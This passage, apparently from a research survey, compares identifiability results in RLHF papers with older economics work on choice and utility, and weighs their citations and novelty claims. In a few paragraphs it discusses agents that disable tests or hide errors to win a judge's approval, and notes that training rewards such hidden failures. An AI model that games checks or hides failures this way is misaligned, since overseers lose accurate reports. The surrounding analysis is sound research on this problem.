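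The developer could use a much longer list of features than the evaluator has in mind, but a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one. In an example with a robot hand and a button, a model that allows a different reward for every arrangement is too ambiguous. Requiring equal rewards for arrangements that differ only by rotation or reflection removes the ambiguity, as long as the evaluator doesn't care about orientation.

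Lang and Forré suggest building covering models from the internal features of large AI models, partly because researchers have had some success translating those features linearly into human concepts. They do not test the proposal. Such a model would still have to represent the evaluator's mistakes as well as the facts, and using more features requires more varied observations to determine all the weights.

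### Preferences and expectations in economics

Economists already knew that choices under uncertainty reflect both what people want and what they expect. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists took this as evidence of a preference for fairness. A selfish proposer could make the same offer. If the proposer has $10 to divide and thinks that the chance of acceptance equals the share offered, offering $5 maximises the expected gain. Manski considers two kinds of preferences and three kinds of expectations, and four of the six combinations lead to an even split.

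The same problem arises with the judge in the programming example. A judge who trusts 80% of passing messages and values a disabled test at −3 prefers the message to an admission of failure 73% of the time. A judge who trusts only 60% of them and values a disabled test at −0.5 prefers it equally often, so we can't tell from the choices which of the two is judging.

Economists usually deal with this by assuming that people's expectations are correct, which Manski finds implausible in most cases. People trying to learn the true probabilities face the same inference problems as economists. Manski recommends asking people for their probabilities and combining the answers with data on their choices. The economist Andrew Caplin traces the broader programme of designing new data for such purposes to Block and Marschak's 1960 work.

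Developers could likewise ask annotators how likely they think it is that an agent disabled a test or hid an error. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) provides some evidence that such beliefs affect preferences. In its experiment, changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences between its actions, though the experiment did not concern beliefs about what the agent had done out of sight.

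Measuring beliefs would supply $B$, but the returns would still be ambiguous up to changes that $B$ sends to zero. Lang and colleagues describe the set of these changes exactly. The set does not depend on the true returns, so a developer who knows the judge's beliefs and the possible trajectories can calculate it before collecting any comparisons, and can then look for observations that would shrink it.

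They also analyse an agent that influences what the judge sees. In Manski's examples, a researcher who is wrong about people's expectations misreads their preferences, but nobody acts to exploit the mistake. In RLHF, training favours whatever the judge overrates, including actions that hide failures. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 how employees neglect work that their employer can't measure. But their employer knows what it wants, while an RLHF developer has to infer what the judge wants from judgements that the agent's actions can distort.

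## What the papers cite and what they claim as new

Economists had written about several of these ambiguities long before RLHF. The citations and claims of novelty in RLHF papers partly show how much researchers drew on that work. Several of the papers below cite one older tradition extensively and the others hardly at all.

### Sources for identifiability in seven works

Zhu and colleagues credit Bradley and Terry, Luce and the statistician Robin Plackett for their choice models, but give no source for the constraint that the weights sum to zero. Pukdee and colleagues also give no source for the fact that adding a constant to the utilities leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues call this fact well known in their paper on DPO, and cite Plackett's 1975 work on rankings and a recent statistical paper by Heejong Bong and Alessandro Rinaldo on when Bradley-Terry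 estimates exist.

Skalse and colleagues draw on econometrics, citing Lewbel for the term "partial identifiability" as well as Rust and later work on dynamic discrete choice. They follow Manski and Elie Tamer in describing the full ambiguity instead of adding assumptions to remove it. Kallus also draws on econometrics, adapting two of the three proposed methods from estimators by Stephen Cosslett (1983) and by Roger Klein and Richard Spady (1993). Knox and colleagues cite Skalse and colleagues on identifiability, and von Neumann and Morgenstern on utility. Rawat, an economist, cites machine-learning papers.

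| Work | Name for the choice model | Sources on what the data leave undetermined | Tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Bradley-Terry-Luce | None for the constraint | None |
| Rafailov and colleagues (DPO) | Bradley-Terry | Plackett; Bong and Rinaldo | Paired comparisons and rankings |
| Skalse and colleagues | Boltzmann distribution | Lewbel, Manski, Tamer, Rust; von Neumann and Morgenstern | Econometrics, decision theory |
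| Knox and colleagues | Luce-Shepard choice rule | Skalse and colleagues; von Neumann and Morgenstern | Alignment, decision theory |
| Kallus | Binary choice with an unknown link | Manski, Cosslett, Klein and Spady | Econometrics |
| Pukdee and colleagues | Bradley-Terry | None for the constant | None |
| Rawat | Binary logit | Cao, Skalse, Knox and Rafailov, each with colleagues | Inverse reinforcement learning, alignment |

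The papers omit different earlier work. Skalse and colleagues cite nothing by Thurstone, Bradley and Terry, or Luce, and their references name McFadden only as an editor of the handbook that contains Rust's chapter. Pukdee and colleagues credit Good, Luce, Yellott and Falmagne, among others, with working out when the Bradley-Terry model fits, but cite neither McFadden nor Manski. The Skalse paper they cite is a different one, from 2022, about policies that score well on a reward without doing what people want.

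Kallus cites neither Skalse and colleagues nor Knox and colleagues. The identification proof relies on the same functional equation as Debreu's uniqueness result, but Kallus cites János Aczél's textbook on functional equations rather than Debreu.

Differences in vocabulary may explain some of this. One paper calls the logistic formula a Boltzmann distribution, another calls it the Luce-Shepard choice rule, and a third calls it a binary logit. Pukdee and colleagues coin the term "conditional preference distribution" and note that older work calls it a choice probability. A search for one of these names will miss much of what other fields published under the others.

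A missing citation is weak evidence that an author didn't know a result. Researchers seldom cite a source for something they regard as common knowledge, and the free constant is a one-line observation. Knox and colleagues list several earlier papers whose authors had acknowledged it, including the InstructGPT paper. Zhu and colleagues cite much statistical work on ranking, including the 2015 paper by Shah and colleagues that probably inspired their constraint. So the table shows which sources authors cite, though they may have learned the idea elsewhere.

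Seven works chosen for their subject also can't show how common each habit is among RLHF researchers. The three literatures share some authors. Stuart Russell co-wrote both the 1999 paper on potential shaping and the paper by Skalse and colleagues. Michael Jordan, a co-author of the Zhu paper, is both a statistician and a machine-learning researcher. Kallus wrote a textbook on causal inference with Vasilis Syrgkanis, the econometrician Victor Chernozhukov and others. Syrgkanis also co-wrote the paper on three-way choices, which takes its identification theorem from Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari.

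### How far the novelty claims reach

Skalse and colleagues make the boldest claim about identification, writing that the ambiguity of trajectory preferences and similar data had not been "formally characterised in any previous work". But for noisy comparisons of full trajectories, the first half of their theorem is the classical result on utility differences, so only the second half, which goes from returns to step rewards, can be new.

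They support the claim by observing that researchers in dynamic discrete choice, preference elicitation and inverse optimal control do not typically use preferences over trajectories as data. That seems right for those fields, but the observation leaves out the economics of choice over time. In 1960, Tjalling Koopmans gave axioms for preferences over infinite sequences of consumption. Under the strongest version of these axioms, a discounted sum of one-period utilities represents the preferences, and the one-period utility is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

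Koopmans's result agrees with a special case of the newer theorem. Suppose a trajectory can start in any state and no state is terminal. A $k$-initial potential must then equal $k$ everywhere, so shaping changes every step's reward by the same amount:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma k - k = r(s,a,s') - (1-\gamma)k.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $k = 10$, the reward for every step falls by 1. Only the reward's zero point is arbitrary, along with its unit if the judge never errs. Koopmans could avoid other potentials because in his setting any consumption can follow any other, and each period's utility depends only on that period's consumption. In an environment with states, an action also determines what can happen next, which creates the larger ambiguity. The novelty claim is therefore plausible for step rewards in such environments, but too broad for preferences over sequences in general.

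Skalse and colleagues also present their way of comparing data with uses as a contribution to an open problem in reward learning, how to choose between kinds of feedback. The underlying idea appears in Jacob Marschak's 1953 argument that a policy decision may require only certain combinations of a model's parameters, so economists need not always identify each one. Skalse and colleagues list a 2005 paper by Victor Aguirregabiria on identifying how people would respond to a new policy, and Rawat and Rust list a 2021 paper by Myrto Kalouptsidi and colleagues on the same kind of question. These economists did not have a catalogue that matches comparisons, demonstrations and returns to the uses of a reward function.

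Kallus makes a similar move and describes it as "shifting the target from structural estimation to policy learning". This is a fair contrast with the econometric methods the paper adapts, which were meant to estimate a finite list of utility parameters. But the paper's central assumption, that policies which fit the choices equally well must agree once the divergence budget is fixed, is an instance of the condition $f \le g$ of Skalse and colleagues. Kallus evidently reached it from econometrics. That two groups arrived at the same criterion is some evidence that it is the right one for RLHF, but it also means that neither can claim the general idea as new.

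Knox and colleagues define "identifiable" differently from Lewbel. They say they prove that the usual model of summed reward "lacks this identifiability property" and that their regret model has it. They call a preference model identifiable if every reward and discount factor that fits unlimited data gives the right set of best policies. Their theorem is correct, but it proves only that the best policies are identified. By Lewbel's definition, comparisons by regret do not identify the reward, because potential shaping leaves regret unchanged.

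One of Knox and colleagues' negative results also overlaps with work they cite. They use a safe option and a bet to illustrate a conclusion about error-free comparisons that the 2023 paper by Skalse and colleagues also reaches. They describe Skalse and colleagues as having changed the learning problem to preferences between distributions over trajectories, but the 2023 paper treats such preferences as one of several kinds of data. Knox and colleagues cite the 2022 version, so the mismatch may reflect revisions. Their results on unknown discount factors and episodes of varying length have no equivalent in the Skalse paper, which assumes a known discount factor and infinite trajectories.

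The two statistical papers claim little about identification. Zhu and colleagues introduce their work as "the first step towards providing a theoretical framework for RLHF", but in their discussion of related work they limit the novelty to learning a good policy from rankings of several responses, with rewards that generalise through features. They credit the bound on the estimation error to earlier research on learning from comparisons, including a 2021 paper by Aldo Pacchiano and colleagues that used preferences between trajectories.

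Pukdee and colleagues say that they "unify known and new results", and some of the known ones are easy to recognise. For example, one of their conditions for the Bradley-Terry model is the strength formula in other notation. It requires each response to a prompt to have a positive number, its strength, such that the odds of choosing one response over another equal the ratio of their strengths. Their account of what a false model recovers resembles Halbert White's 1982 result in *Econometrica* that maximum likelihood finds the member of a model family closest to the truth. They cite White when they discuss modelling the full distribution of the data. Their own theorem derives the version for choice probabilities and shows how the mix of compared pairs affects the result, which is the part a developer needs.

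### An economist's comment on the alignment results

Rawat's survey runs to more than 300 pages and discusses structural identification in RLHF in one paragraph, followed by the worked example of the engine. Rawat writes that Bradley-Terry and DPO identify only differences in reward, and only where comparisons cover the relevant options. Rawat then cites Cao and colleagues, Skalse and colleagues, and Knox and colleagues for the finding that many rewards can explain the same behaviour or preferences.

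Rawat's next sentence traces a line from McFadden through Rust and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to DPO. Rawat cites Skalse and colleagues and Knox and colleagues separately, just before this line, for results on inverse reinforcement learning. That label fits half of the paper by Skalse and colleagues and hardly fits the one by Knox and colleagues, which studies comparisons. Earlier in the same chapter, Rawat says that RLHF is not an inverse problem in that sense.

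Rawat's survey accepts the alignment results and doesn't say that economists had proved them first. It concludes that RLHF can produce useful policies, but that its reward is "partially identified, aggregation-dependent, and limited by the offline support" of the data. It cites the DPO paper for the free constant in each state, although it could have cited McFadden's model, which has the same constant. The DPO citation suits the example, which applies DPO's formula.

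This is only Rawat's view, and he is not a detached reader. He thanks Rust for encouraging the survey and co-wrote its companion with him, so it is unsurprising that he traces the ancestry through Rust's work. An independent review of the theorems by a choice theorist would be more convincing.

Rawat also offers a reason why the fields developed apart. Econometricians mostly work with data they did not generate, so they must ask whether another model would fit equally well. Reinforcement learning researchers usually have a simulator that produces as many trajectories as they like, so they worry mainly about whether an algorithm will converge with the available compute. This explanation is persuasive for games and robots, where the reward is given, but less so for RLHF. Developers can generate any number of responses, but they have to infer the reward from human judgements and cannot use a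 simulator to determine what those judgements mean. Like econometricians, they must therefore ask whether another model would fit equally well.

So far, the literatures overlap most in work on inferring rewards from an agent's behaviour rather than from comparisons. Skalse and colleagues, Rawat, and Rawat and Rust all cite Cao and colleagues on this problem. Rawat and Rust also list an introduction to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning by Adam Gleave and Sam Toyer; Gleave is also one of Skalse's co-authors. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* treats the two fields in its title as frameworks for the same task, and notes that Gumbel noise in dynamic discrete choice and an entropy bonus in inverse reinforcement learning lead to the same choice rule. Rawat describes the econometric work that connects these fields to DPO as "an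 emerging working-paper literature".
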